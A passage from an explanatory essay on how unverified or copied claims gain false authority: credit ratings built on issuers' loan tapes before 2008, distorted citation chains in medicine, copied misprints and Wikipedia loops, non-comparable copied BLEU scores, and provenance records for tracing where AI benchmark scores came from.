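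People can also mistake plausibility for confirmation when they assess claims about AI. An engineer may find that a developer's account of a new training method makes sense, as the contractors did with Curveball's design. That is a reason to think the method could work, but it is not evidence that the developer used it or got the reported results.

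## Credit ratings and data supplied by issuers

Many of the analysts who relied on Curveball did not know who their source was, but credit rating agencies did not have that excuse in the years before the 2008 financial crisis. They knew that their data on US home loans came from the lenders and banks selling those loans, and they used it without checking it.

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Standard & Poor's (S&P), one of the largest agencies, grades debts from AAA at the top to D for default. Debts below the BBB band count as speculative, and many pension funds and insurers avoid them.

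A mortgage-backed security pays investors out of the monthly payments on a pool of home loans. A bank buys thousands of loans from lenders, pools them and sells claims on the pool in layers called tranches. Losses fall on the lowest tranche first. If a pool contains $100 million of loans and the tranches below the top one total $20 million, holders of the top tranche lose nothing until losses pass $20 million. To rate that tranche, an agency has to estimate whether losses could exceed that amount. Before the crisis, agencies typically gave AAA ratings to 80% to 95% of a pool of riskier loans.

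The bank that creates a security chooses and pays the agencies that rate it, so it can hire a different agency if it expects a low rating. Egan-Jones, a much smaller agency, charges investors instead.

### From loan file to investor

A mortgage starts with a loan file containing the borrower's application, evidence of income, a credit report and an appraiser's valuation of the house. On low-documentation loans, the lender accepted the borrower's stated income with little or no proof. UT News' *Lending Fraud Could Wreck Economy Again* (2020) points out that appraisers depended on lenders for work. They therefore had a reason to value the house highly enough for the loan to go ahead.

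The lender then entered the main facts about each loan in a data sheet called a loan tape, including the loan amount, the value of the house, the borrower's credit score, whether the borrower would live there and whether there was a second mortgage.

A bank considering buying the loans could hire a due-diligence firm to check some of them. *Testimony of Vicki Beal* (Beal, 2010) describes how Clayton Holdings, a major due-diligence firm, did this. Clients usually had 10% to 20% of the pool checked. Clayton checked the tape against the loan files, and each loan against the lender's own guidelines, but did not confirm that the papers in the files were authentic. It could therefore catch a mistyped income, but could easily miss one the borrower had backed up with a forged payslip.

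The rating agencies fed the tape into their models. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *All In*, a chapter in the official US inquiry into the crisis, the agencies did not review individual mortgages or check that the loans were what the banks said they were. Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, had reported the same problem in July 2008 after examining Fitch, Moody's and S&P. The agencies told the staff that others were responsible for checking the data. The SEC (2009) described the staff's findings to a Senate committee.

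Investors received a prospectus from the bank as well as the rating. An SEC official told the inquiry that the agency had not reviewed the supplements describing each offering.

| Step | Data passed on | Usual check | Accepted unverified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrower to lender | application, income, appraisal | varied, with little on low-documentation loans | stated income |
| Lender to bank | loan tape | comparison of a sample with the files | papers in the files, and the tape for loans outside the sample |
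| Bank to rating agency | loan tape | none on individual loans | the whole tape |
| Bank to investor | prospectus and rating | no SEC review of the supplement | descriptions of the loans |

The prospectus and the rating both relied on data from the lender, but an investor who read both could easily have thought that two independent sources agreed about the quality of the loans.

### What happened to Clayton's results

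Clayton rejected 28% of the loans it reviewed between January 2006 and June 2007, and the banks accepted 39% of the rejected loans anyway. Credit Slips' *They Really Did Know the Loans Were Bad…* (2010) reports 255,802 rejections among about 911,000 loans, so the banks accepted roughly 100,000 loans that Clayton had rejected. The share of rejected loans that a bank accepted ranged from 29% at Goldman Sachs and Washington Mutual to 51% at JP Morgan.

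Beal explained that some rejected loans had serious problems, such as a missing appraisal, while others had trivial ones, such as a credit score of 640 where the guidelines required 650. Moody's argued that a bank with very strict guidelines could accept many exceptions and still have safer loans than a bank with loose guidelines and no exceptions. The 28% is therefore the share of loans that did not fit their description, and the share involving fraud could be much lower.

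The reviews removed few of the failing loans from the pools. Suppose a bank has Clayton check a random 100 loans from a pool of 1,000. At the average rates, 28 loans fail the check, and the bank removes 17 and accepts the other 11. If the 900 unchecked loans would fail at the same rate, another 252 failing loans stay in the pool. The final pool contains 983 loans, of which 263 (27%) would fail the check, compared with 28% before the review.

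The actual effect depended on how the bank chose its sample. If it picked the loans that looked worst, the other 900 would be better than assumed here. Clayton generally did not know whether a sample was random.

Removing 17 loans was much less useful than learning that about a quarter of the other 900 probably had similar problems. But Clayton's reports belonged to the banks, which used them to negotiate lower prices with lenders. Beal did not know of any reports reaching investors or rating agencies as part of the process. Prospectuses typically warned that a "substantial number" of loans would be exceptions to the guidelines, but did not disclose the failure rate or how few loans anyone had checked.

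Keith Johnson, then Clayton's president, told the inquiry he had shown some results to the rating agencies and suggested they use them. They thought the data was "great" but did not want it. Johnson presumed they were worried about having to give lower ratings and losing business. This is only his account of their motives, but it fits the agencies' usual practice of rating pools without such data.

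Fremont, a lender, also had a policy of putting loans that a bank had removed into new pools until buyers had removed them three times. With random samples of 10% and the average rates above, a failing loan would have about a 6% chance of removal from each pool, and fewer than one in 4,000 failing loans would be removed from three pools in a row.

### Comparing loan tapes with outside records

Researchers later used records that did not come from the sellers to measure the errors that Clayton's method could miss. In *Asset Quality Misrepresentation by Financial Intermediaries*, Piskorski, Seru and Witkin (2015) compared what investors had been told about mortgages with credit-bureau records of the same borrowers' debts. They counted a loan as misreported if the seller had reported no second mortgage but the credit bureau had a record of one. A borrower with an unreported second mortgage owns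 less of the house than it seems and has less to lose by defaulting. An early version of the study covered 1.9 million loans from 2005 to 2007, according to SLCG Economic Consulting's *Misrepresentation of Asset Quality in RMBS*.

Griffin and Maturana (2016), in *Who Facilitated Misreporting in Securitized Loans?*, looked for unreported second mortgages, buyers wrongly described as living in the house, and inflated appraisals. Kruger and Maturana (2021), in *Collateral misreporting in the residential mortgage-backed security market*, focused on appraisals, which they compared with valuations from an automated model.

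| Study | What it found in the data | Later performance |
|---|---|---|
| Piskorski and colleagues | false information about the borrower's equity in 7–14% of loans | default rate 70% higher than for similar loans |
| Griffin and Maturana | at least one of three signs of misreporting in about 48% of loans | 51% more likely to fall behind on payments |
| Kruger and Maturana | appraisals 5% above automated valuations on average | high appraisals predicted missed payments and investors' losses |

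The 7–14% and the 48% differ mainly because Griffin and Maturana counted more kinds of misreporting. A separate draft study by Yavas and Zhu, *Misreporting of Second Liens in Portfolio Mortgages and Privately Securitized Mortgages*, supports the lower range for second mortgages alone. They found second mortgages on just over 33% of loans that banks had sold to investors, and more than 40% of all the second mortgages in their data were underreported. Multiplying the two gives an estimate of about 13% of loans with an underreported second mortgage.

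Griffin and Maturana found that in two-thirds of the cases where a second mortgage was missing from the data, the same lender had made both loans, so borrowers who lied were not the only problem. The lender had the correct information, but it was lost somewhere between the loan file and the investor. Piskorski and colleagues also concluded that the false information probably entered late in the chain. Misreporting was about as common on loans with full documentation as on those with little, so requiring more documents did not offer much protection.

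The appraisals show how appraisers can match a target price instead of measuring a house's value. Kruger and Maturana found that 45% of appraisals for house purchases exactly equalled the purchase price, and that almost none fell below it. An appraisal that nearly always supports the sale provides little evidence that the house is worth the price. UT News appears to repeat the 45% figure, but describes it as the share of cases where the appraisal matched the loan. This is a different claim, because it would mean that nearly half of the buyers had put no money down.

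### Whether investors were fooled

In an earlier version of their study, Piskorski, Seru and Witkin (2013) found no evidence that investors had paid less for securities containing misreported loans. Kruger and Maturana similarly found that inflated appraisals had essentially no effect on the prices of securities, although borrowers with high appraisals paid higher interest rates. Lenders therefore seem to have recognised some of the risk and charged for it, while the investors who took on that risk did not.

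Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta disputed the importance of deception, arguing in *Asset-Quality Misrepresentation as a Factor in the Financial Crisis* (2013) that it had little or no effect on investors' decisions. In a reply to an early version of Griffin and Maturana's paper, the Atlanta Fed (2013) added that the misreporting hardly affected investors' forecasts of defaults and could be read as a measure of how careful lenders had been.

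Both sides could be partly right, because investors can forecast average losses well from bad data if its errors have always been the same. Suppose that 10% of correctly reported loans default and that 17% of loans with a hidden second mortgage do, which matches the 70% difference above. If one loan in ten has always had a hidden second mortgage, the past default rate for loans reported as having no second mortgage will be 10.7%. An investor who expects that rate to continue will be right on average without knowing that any second mortgages are hidden. But the investor will pay the same price for a pool where three loans in ten have a hidden second mortgage, and that pool's default rate will be 12.1%.

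The same arithmetic suggests that false data cannot explain most of the crisis on its own. If 14% of loans are misreported and default 70% more often, the pool's default rate rises only from 10% to about 11%. With Griffin and Maturana's figures, it rises to about 12.4%, if missed payments are a fair stand-in for defaults. Neither increase would normally threaten a tranche with a 20% cushion. The fall in house prices did much more damage, though Griffin has found signs that fraud had helped push them up. If so, the full effect of the false data was larger than these estimates.

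### False inputs and biased judgement

A rating agency can give an inaccurate rating because its data is false or because it judges correct data too generously. Checking the loan data would help with false data, but would not stop an agency from adjusting its model to please a client.

There is good evidence that agencies were under pressure to be generous. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published an internal S&P email from May 2004 whose writer complained of losing a "huge" mortgage deal to Moody's and linked the loss to S&P's rating criteria. UT News cites a study of the adjustments agencies made to the results of their standard models. Without those adjustments, a security rated AAA would have received only BBB.

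The agencies' reported refusal of Clayton's data involved both problems. The data on the loans was poor, and if Johnson was right, the agencies had a commercial reason not to find out how poor it was.

Xia (2014), in *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality*, studied whether an investor-paid agency could improve the ratings of one that issuers pay. Xia compared the ratings of companies by S&P, the issuer-paid agency, before and after Egan-Jones, the investor-paid one, began to cover them. After that, S&P's ratings responded more to changes in a company's credit risk. Financial markets also reacted more strongly when S&P changed a rating, according to CFA Institute's summary of the study, *Can Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies Improve the Information Quality* (2014).

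A likely explanation is that S&P became more careful once investors could compare its ratings with those of an agency that issuers did not pay. But Egan-Jones chose which companies to cover, and it may have chosen ones already under more scrutiny. These were also ratings of companies, many of which publish audited accounts. A rating from Egan-Jones could discourage S&P from being too generous, but it would not have revealed a second mortgage missing from a loan tape.

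*Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025) found that neither investor-paid nor issuer-paid ratings were better overall. It compared bond ratings from Egan-Jones, which charges investors, with those from three agencies that charge issuers. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was less strict and about as accurate or less so.

Investors can also want a biased rating, because an upgrade benefits those who own a company's bonds and a downgrade benefits those who have bet against the company. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) reports at least three instances in which information about a client's position reached Sean Egan, the founder and main analyst of Egan-Jones.

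### Rules on sharing and checking data

After the crisis, US regulators tried to make it easier for agencies to check one another. Cleary Gottlieb's *SEC Publishes Final Rules for Credit Rating Agencies, Reproposes Others* describes a 2009 proposal to give competing agencies access to any information a bank gave one agency to obtain a rating for a mortgage-backed or similar security. The SEC adopted this as part of Rule 17g-5 later that year. An agency the bank has not hired can now use the same data to publish its own rating.

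The rule targets biased judgement. A second agency with no fee at stake can show that the first was too generous, but it gets no new information about the loans. If the issuer's loan data leaves out second mortgages, every agency that uses it will make the same mistake, so three matching ratings could be little better evidence than one. An agency also has little reason to do the work without a fee, except to build its reputation.

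In the Dodd–Frank Act of 2010, Congress dealt more directly with the data. Under the U.S. Code's *Registration of nationally recognized statistical rating organizations*, a bank that hires an outside firm to review the loans behind a security must publish the firm's findings. The firm must also give a written certification to any agency that rates the security. Agencies must disclose how reliable their data was and consider credible and potentially significant information from people other than the issuer.

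If these rules had applied in 2006, investors could have seen Clayton's failure rates and applied them to the loans that nobody had checked. The agencies would also have found it much harder to justify ignoring the data. But publishing a review does not make it more thorough. If the reviewer assumes the papers in the loan file are genuine, anyone who relies on the findings makes the same assumption.

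European Union rules require agencies to take measures to ensure that their information is of sufficient quality and comes from reliable sources. For mortgage-backed and similar securities, agencies must also disclose whether they assessed the checks on the underlying loans themselves or relied on someone else's assessment. Since 2013, issuers of such securities have generally had to hire at least two agencies. As with Rule 17g-5, this adds a second judgement, but both agencies may rely on the same data.

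Some practices began to change before the new US rules took full effect. Beal said in September 2010 that rating agencies had started to call for independent reviews of loan samples and disclosure of all exceptions, and that in a few recent deals they had looked at the reviewers' findings before giving a rating.

It is harder to show that the reforms made ratings more accurate. Valentin Dimitrov, Darius Palia and Leo Tang reported in 2015 that after Dodd–Frank, agencies gave corporate bonds lower ratings, issued more false warnings, and made less informative downgrades. The agencies may have become more cautious to protect themselves without becoming more accurate. The study covered corporate bonds, so it does not show whether the new disclosures improved the ratings of mortgage pools.

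SEC staff now examine the registered agencies every year and must publish a summary of their essential findings. The SEC's *Office of Credit Ratings Reports and Studies* lists the most recent report, from April 2026. The law bars the SEC from regulating the substance of ratings or the methods behind them, so examiners can object if an agency breaks its own procedures but cannot order it to use a better model. Concern about generous ratings has also moved to newer markets. In October 2025 the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, warned that ratings of private loans might be inflated.

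### Defaults and AI scores

Like a rating agency with a loan tape, the researchers who score AI companies' submissions depend on data from the party they are assessing. However, a credit rating is a prediction that eventually gets tested. By 2008 it was obvious that many AAA ratings had been wrong, because borrowers had stopped paying. If a developer gives a false figure for the energy it used to train a model, there may never be an event that exposes it. Benchmark scores are easier to test, since outsiders can run the model again while it is still available.

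The test can also come too late to be useful. Agencies have rated debts for decades, so investors can compare old ratings with what happened and trust an agency less if its record is poor. AI companies replace their models within months, so buyers may have moved on to the next model by the time outsiders show that a score was too high. The developer's record would still help buyers judge its next announcement.

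University and nonprofit indices of AI companies generally do not charge the companies they grade, so they lack the main reason rating agencies had for giving generous ratings. But no regulator examines the indices each year, and they usually have no power to demand a company's records. An index without the agencies' conflict of interest can therefore still repeat the same kind of false data.

Clayton's results suggest that AI auditors could report how many scores they checked, how they chose them and how many failed, particularly at the assurance levels where they would reproduce a sample of a company's tests. Readers need these details to interpret a corrected table. If an auditor checks 10 of a developer's 100 reported scores and finds 3 wrong, the developer could correct those 3 and publish nothing else. Its table would then look as if it had passed an audit, although perhaps 27 of the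 other 90 scores would also be wrong.

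## Citation chains in research

Research papers list their sources, so anyone who doubts a claim can look up the original experiment. Investors could not do this with Clayton's findings on home loans, and analysts could not do it with Curveball's claims. But many people don't check references, and researchers who have traced well-known claims back to their sources have found that some rested on very little evidence.

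### Beta amyloid in muscle

Inclusion body myositis is a disease that gradually weakens the muscles. Many researchers came to believe that patients' muscle fibres produce beta amyloid, a protein known for its role in Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein injures the fibres. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced how this belief spread.

Greenberg, a neurologist, searched PubMed, an index of medical papers, for English-language papers that might discuss beta amyloid or two closely related molecules in muscle disease. Of 766 papers, 242 contained statements about the claim. He collected each statement with its references, which he classified as supportive, neutral or critical. A second investigator checked 17% of the papers, including all those with experimental data. The finished network had 675 citations.

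The four papers with data that became leading authorities for the claim all came from the same laboratory. Two of them probably reported mostly the same data without citing each other. The laboratory had not counted the affected fibres, and its reagents could not reliably distinguish beta amyloid from the larger protein it comes from. Because the papers share these flaws, they are much weaker evidence than four independent papers would be.

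Six other papers contained data that weakened or contradicted the claim. In three of these, independent laboratories examined 35 patients in total. They found no affected fibres in 28 patients and at most five in each of the others, although a typical biopsy contains thousands of fibres. Two more papers, from the same laboratory as the four supportive papers, reported that some of the molecules also appeared in regenerating muscle in other diseases.

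The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to these ten papers, or about 50 each. The six critical papers received about two each. The laboratory's reputation can't explain the difference, since the same laboratory had produced papers on both sides. Its own researchers never cited one of their critical papers, although they cited other data papers on beta amyloid 104 times. Greenberg calls this citation bias, but he also suggests fairly innocent causes. Authors have little to add about something they did not find, and many may not have known about the critical data, because no review article mentioned it.

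The second mechanism is amplification, in which authors support a claim by citing reviews and other papers that contain no data on it. Greenberg measured this by counting citation paths, the chains of references that lead from one paper to another. Suppose a review cites four data papers and 50 later papers cite the review. Those 54 citations create 200 two-step paths from the later papers to the data, with no new experiments. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations grew sevenfold to 636, while supportive paths grew 777-fold to 220,553. The critical view had 21 citations and 28 paths. Of all the paths, 95% ran through four reviews by one research group.

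The number of citation paths is a poor measure of distortion on its own, because a sound claim would also gain paths quickly if it appeared in popular reviews. Stronger evidence of distortion is that the reviews cited one side's data.

Greenberg also found several ways in which authors changed or invented support for a claim:

| Greenberg's term | What authors did | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Citation diversion | cited a paper but altered its meaning | three papers cited a study as confirmation, though it had found none of the protein in three of five patients |
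| Citation transmutation | restated a hypothesis as a fact | deposits that "may represent early changes" became deposits that appear before other damage |
| Dead end citation | cited a paper that does not address the claim | 9 of 37 citations about the timing of the damage |
| Back door invention | cited conference abstracts as if they were full papers | 17 citations to 12 abstracts |

The change from "may" to a statement of fact resembles what happened to Curveball's story, but here the original wording was public, and anyone could have compared it with the later version.

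Greenberg also found these practices in grant proposals. He requested 27 proposals that the US National Institutes of Health had funded and received nine, eight of which contained citation bias or invented support.

None of this shows that the claim is false, and Greenberg did no experiments to test it. He ran a simulation in which everyone who made the claim also cited the critical data available at the time, and five of the six critical papers then became authorities too. Greenberg concluded that opinion would have been balanced without the bias, but a balanced reference list would be misleading if one side had much better data. Only new work on muscle tissue could settle whether beta amyloid injures it.

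Other researchers have found similar patterns. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes a citation network built from 51 follow-up studies of surgery to remove cancer that had spread to the lungs. Only two papers in the network cited an article that questioned whether the operation worked. *Selective citation in scientific literature* reports a milder effect in research on bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, where papers that reported harm to health were 1.5 times as likely to be cited as those that did not. Researchers chose these topics individually, so the cases do not show how common the problem is across science.

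### A five-sentence letter about addiction

In January 1980 the *New England Journal of Medicine* printed a letter from Jane Porter and Hershel Jick of Boston University Medical Center. They had looked through files on 39,946 hospital patients, of whom 11,882 had received at least one narcotic. They found four reasonably well documented cases of addiction among patients with no history of it, or about one for every 3,000 patients given narcotics, and concluded that addiction was rare in such patients. The five-sentence letter did not describe how they had looked for addiction.

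Leung, Macdonald and colleagues (2017), in *A 1980 Letter on the Risk of Opioid Addiction*, found 608 citations of the letter up to March 2017. Eleven other letters published in the same journal around the same time had a median of 11 citations. Two reviewers independently judged how each citing article presented the letter's conclusions. They found that 439 articles (72.2%) used it to support the claim that people who take opioids for pain seldom become addicted, and 491 (80.8%) did not mention that the letter's patients had been in hospital. These two groups add up to 322 more than the total, so at least 322 articles, just over half, did both.

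The missing detail matters because doctors were using the letter to judge a different treatment. A patient who takes a few doses after an operation has much less chance to become addicted than one who takes opioids for months to treat a bad back. The letter's figures could be accurate for the first kind of patient and still be useless for the second. They may also be too low for the first kind. David Juurlink, who led the 2017 analysis, told CBS News that hospital databases in 1980 were very limited and that some cases could have come to light after patients went home.

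Some authors made more serious errors than leaving out a detail. *A cautionary tale*, from the Association of Health Care Journalists, quotes a 1998 article that described patients with pain and no history of abuse as "literally at no risk for addiction". A 1994 article assumed that the letter was about cancer patients. As late as 2014, other authors called the letter a study and cited its four cases as proof that addiction from medical opioids is very rare.

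Leung and colleagues wrote that they believed these citations contributed to the North American opioid crisis by easing doctors' concerns. Juurlink told CBS News that it was hard to overstate the letter's role. In *Limited evidence, faulty reasoning, and potential for a global opioid crisis*, Becker and Fiellin (2017) thought it unlikely that the letter by itself had a profound effect on medical care.

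The citation counts can't settle this disagreement because they don't measure what doctors read or prescribed. Citations rose sharply after the painkiller OxyContin came out in 1995, so opioid promotion could have increased both citations and prescriptions. In 2007 OxyContin's manufacturer and three of its executives pleaded guilty to charges of misleading regulators, doctors and patients about the risk of addiction. Many doctors may have heard that the risk was low without seeing the letter or an article that cited it.

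Approving citations of the letter had become much less common by 2017, when the journal added an editor's note warning readers that authors had cited it heavily and uncritically. Becker and Fiellin called the step unprecedented. The note came 37 years after publication and did not change the hundreds of articles that had already cited the letter.

The related idea of pseudoaddiction had even less evidence than Porter and Jick's claim, which at least rested on a count. Doctors coined the term in 1989 for patients who seem addicted but are seeking opioids because their pain is undertreated. Greene and Chambers (2015), in *Pseudoaddiction*, found 224 articles that discussed the idea by 2014. Only 18 added to it or questioned it, all with anecdotes or theory, and none of the 224 tested it with data.

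### How often references misstate their source

These cases are notorious, so they are a poor guide to the ordinary rate of error. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 studies in which researchers compared a total of 32,074 statements in medical publications with their cited sources. An estimated 16.9% of the statements were wrong in some way (95% interval 14.1% to 20.0%). About half of these, or 8.0% of all statements, contained major errors, which usually means that the source did not support the claim at all.

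Results varied widely around the average, and Baethge and Jergas calculated that a new study of the same kind could plausibly find an error rate anywhere from 5% to 46%. Journals with a higher impact factor, a measure of how often people cite them, had slightly lower error rates, but the link was too weak to help a reader decide what to trust.

Ten years earlier, the same two researchers had reviewed 28 studies and estimated a much higher rate, 25.4% (Jergas and Baethge, 2015, *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*). The method has since changed, so the fall to 16.9% does not show that authors have become more careful. Some studies reported only how many references they had checked, but authors cite the same reference 1.56 times on average. At that average, 100 references support about 156 statements, so 25 errors give a rate of 25% per reference but 16% per statement. With this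 correction, the 28 older studies give 17.0%, and the newer analysis shows no improvement since the 1980s.

The correction may be too large. Error rates averaged 21.5% in studies that needed no correction and 12.7% in those that did, so the true figure could easily be above 17%.

Small error rates compound along a citation chain. Suppose each author relies on the previous paper without checking the original, and introduces a major error 8% of the time. After five steps, about one chain in three would contain at least one major error (1 − 0.92⁵ ≈ 34%). Such chains do occur. In the studies that checked for it, 5.3% of statements cited a secondary source, such as a review, instead of the original.

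The 16.9% figure also excludes the main problem Greenberg found. An author who accurately cites four supportive papers and ignores six critical ones has made no error by this definition.

Baethge and Jergas expect AI could make matters worse or better. An AI writing tool that relies on published papers may repeat their mistakes, while a tool that compares each statement with its source could catch them. They give no data on either effect. The most recent statements in their sample date from 2022, so they suggest their estimate may be one of the last that AI has barely affected.

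### Copied misprints

One reason for these errors is that authors often copy references from other papers' lists. *Theory of citing* (Simkin and Roychowdhury, 2011) uses misprints to estimate how often this happens. By late 2002, a 1973 physics paper by Kosterlitz and Thouless had 4,301 citations, of which 196 had a mistake in the volume, page number or year. But there were only 45 different mistakes, and one wrong page number appeared 78 times. It is hard to believe that 78 authors made the same mistake independently.

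If 45 of the misprints were original, the other 151 were copies, about 3.4 for each original. Simkin and Roychowdhury assumed that authors copy correct references as often as misprinted ones. There would then be about 3.4 references copied from elsewhere for every one taken from the original paper, making the share taken from the original 1/(1 + 3.4), or about 23%. Allowing for new mistakes made while copying lowers this to 22%.

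For the twelve papers they examined, this method gives estimates of 42% to 89% for the share of references that were copied. They summarize the share as 70% to 90%, which is towards the top of that range. All twelve papers are famous, because only famous papers have enough misprints in the references to them to count, and authors may be especially likely to cite a famous paper out of habit.

Simkin and Roychowdhury call people who copy references "non-readers", but concede that they cannot prove these people didn't read the papers. Someone could read a paper and still paste the reference from another list to save typing. The misprints show where an author got the reference, but not how the author learned what the paper says.

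The CIA used the same reasoning to trace the uranium reports to forged documents. The method only works on mistakes, though, because an accurate copy contains no evidence that it was copied.

### Encyclopedia loops

A claim can end up as its own source when someone adds it to Wikipedia without a citation, a journalist repeats it without saying where it came from, and a later Wikipedia editor cites the journalist's article to support it. Input described this loop in its coverage of a 2011 hoax in which an anonymous prankster credited a university friend with inventing the toaster.

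According to Wikipedia's *Brazilian aardvark*, a 17-year-old student added the nickname "Brazilian aardvark" to the article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, in July 2008. It stayed there for six years and spread to hundreds of websites, several newspapers and books from university presses. Because the student had made the nickname up, the later uses almost certainly go back to his edit, much as a shared misprint points to a shared source. Unlike a false claim about who invented the toaster, however, a nickname becomes true if enough people use it.

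Most loops are harder to recognise. Wikipedia keeps a dated record of every edit, so a reader can check whether a statement is older than the article cited for it. If it is, the article cannot have been the statement's original source, though the journalist may have researched the point separately.

A loop can also be hard to undo. In 2011 the BBC repeated Wikipedia's wrong release year for a Casio watch. Primary sources gave a different year, but Wikipedia's editors normally treat the BBC as reliable, and the wrong year stayed. Editors restored the right year only after a US television station covered the mix-up in 2019, which gave them a news article to cite.

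Documentation of AI models could develop the same kind of loop. If a comparison site copies a developer's score and the developer then cites the site as outside support, readers would see two sources for one measurement.

### Copied scores in machine translation

Machine learning researchers also copy numbers from earlier papers. *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (Marie, Fujita and Rubino, 2021) reviewed 769 papers from 2010 to 2020 that compared at least two translation systems. Of these, 98.8% used BLEU, a score that measures how closely a system's output matches a human translation. Before 2015, researchers rarely compared their own BLEU scores with copied ones, but nearly 40% of papers did so in 2019 and 2020.

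Most authors who copied scores said so, which makes this different from claim laundering. The trouble is that a correctly copied and attributed score may not be comparable with the scores beside it. To demonstrate this, Marie and colleagues took the output of two systems from a 2020 competition and changed only how they prepared the text for scoring:

| Preparation of the text | BLEU, Japanese to English | BLEU, Chinese to English |
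|---|---|---|
| None | 25.5 | 36.6 |
| All letters in lower case | 26.9 | 38.2 |
| Punctuation standardised | 25.5 | 37.8 |
| Text split into tokens (words and punctuation marks) | 26.7 | 37.1 |
| Punctuation standardised and text split more aggressively | 27.8 | 39.5 |

The translations are the same in every row, so an author who copied the 25.5 from an earlier paper and scored the same Japanese system with the last method would report a 2.3-point improvement where there was none. In the competition, the two best Japanese-to-English systems by BLEU were only 1.1 points apart, a gap that most authors would have treated as a real improvement. Human judges ranked the system with the second-highest BLEU score first.

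Marie and colleagues also found that in 38.5% of papers from 2019 and 2020, authors compared systems trained on different data. They checked for this only in papers with copied scores, so if this percentage and the one for copied scores both refer to all papers from those years, nearly every paper that copied scores had the problem. When they trained an English-to-German system without sentences longer than 60 tokens, it scored 26.6, compared with 30.9 when the limit was 120. A filtering step that authors rarely describe could therefore make a new method appear to beat an old one by four points.

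In 38 papers from those two years (17.4%), the authors made all four mistakes: they relied on BLEU alone, copied scores without a standard scoring tool, used different data and did not test whether the difference could be due to chance. They could not have run the usual test on a copied score, because the test requires the rival system's translations. Marie and colleagues accept that some of these papers may have reached the right conclusion, but the comparisons could not support it.

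AI developers' comparison tables can lead to the same mistake when they include copied scores. Machine translation researchers have had a partial remedy since 2018, a tool called SacreBLEU. It prepares the text in a standard way and prints a short "signature" with each score that records details such as the test set, the treatment of capital letters and the software version. Two scores with the same signature are comparable as measurements. Many researchers who used the tool left the signature out, and some compared its scores with ones from other tools. The signature also does not record what data a system was trained on, so it would not have revealed the filtering problem.

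## Recording where evidence about a model came from

SacreBLEU's signature records how someone calculated a translation score. To tell a new measurement from a copy, a reader also needs to know who tested the model and whether the page took its score from an earlier page.

### What a useful record contains

The table lists eight details that a record should include and, for each, a mistake that can happen if it is missing. Both pairs of Llama scores and the example of the cut-off answers come from Batzner and colleagues.

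| Detail | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Exact claim, including the metric | Llama-2-7B scores 5.47 or 8.79 on the same text, depending on whether the tester averages its errors over tokens or words |
| Model version | readers apply the score of OpenAI's prerelease o3 to the o3 that customers got |
| Who ran the test, and who gave them access | a developer's score looks like an outsider's |
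| Evaluation setup | LLaMA 65B scores 63.7 or 48.8 on MMLU with two different software packages |
| Date of the test | readers apply Claude Fable 5's June score to the re-released version |
| Raw outputs | nobody notices that a model scored zero because software cut off its answers |
| Who published this copy | readers don't know whom to ask for a correction |
| Link to the earlier record | a copy counts as a second measurement |

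When a report omits the setup behind a score, readers can't correct for it by adding or subtracting a few points, because the same setup can raise one model's score and lower another's. On CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 51.1% with a scaffold called CORE-Agent and 42.2% with another called Claude Code. Opus 4.5 scored 42.2% with CORE-Agent and 77.8% with Claude Code.

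### The PROV model

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, published a general model for this kind of record, called PROV, in 2013. PROV has three basic elements. An entity is a thing, such as a document, dataset or score. An activity, such as a test run, happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent is a person, organisation or program with some responsibility for an activity or entity.

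Named links connect these elements. Most of them point back in time, from a result to whatever it came from. Amazon's score for Ergo on AI SWE would need at least four:

| Link | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| used | Amazon's test run | Ergo's weights and the AI SWE tasks |
| was generated by | the score of 65.4 | the test run |
| was associated with | the test run | Amazon |
| was derived from | the 65.4% in The Rundown AI's report | Amazon's announcement |

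PROV's derivation link matters most for spotting copies. It has special versions for a quotation, a revision and a primary source, so a record can distinguish a site that reprints a score from one that corrects it. PROV also lets people record who supplied a set of links, which is useful because the links are themselves claims and may be false.

### Counting the origins

Once the links exist, a person or a program can count measurements in six steps:

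1. Group the claims that concern the same model version, benchmark and metric.
2. Link each copied claim to the one its author copied. Dates help here, because nobody can copy a page that does not exist yet.
3. Follow the links back until they stop, and identify the test run behind the original score.
4. Count the runs. Several pages about one run count once, even if different organisations published them.
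5. Compare each pair of runs, and flag any that share questions, scoring software or access supplied by the developer.
6. List claims without a traceable run separately, as claims of unknown origin.

A score that averages several others needs a link to each of them. Links can form a loop, for example when a developer cites a comparison site that copied the developer's own figure. The sources in a loop don't count as additional evidence unless one of them also links to a test run.

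A matching score is weaker evidence of where a figure came from than a link to its source. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so possible scores are about half a percentage point apart, and two separate runs can easily produce the same score.

Suppose a buyer finds six pages about an invented model's score on one benchmark:

| Page | Score | Copied from | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's announcement | 82% | original | developer |
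| Developer's model card | 82% | original, same run | developer |
| News report | 82% | announcement | developer |
| Comparison site | 82% | model card | developer |
| Laboratory's report | 74% | original | laboratory |
| Software directory | 74% | laboratory's report | laboratory |

The six pages trace back to two measurements. The laboratory bought ordinary access to the model and used its own scoring software, so neither the access nor the scoring needs a flag. But both runs used the same public questions, so a leak could have raised both scores. If the shared questions account for half the variance in each run's errors, the two runs count as about 1.3 independent ones under the formula for related sources.

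### Every Eval Ever, field by field

Every Eval Ever, whose database supplied the census of published scores, is also a format for recording them. Each test run gets a structured file with a small set of required fields and many optional ones. Reuel and colleagues reproduce a file for a test of the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking by Writer, the US developer that also appeared in the 2025 transparency index:

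| Field | What it holds | Writer's file |
|---|---|---|
| `evaluation_id` | an identifier for the run | benchmark, model and the time someone created the record (29 April 2026) |
| `source_metadata` | who supplied the result, and their relationship to the developer | Writer, third party |
| `eval_library` | the testing software | wasp, version 0.3.0 |
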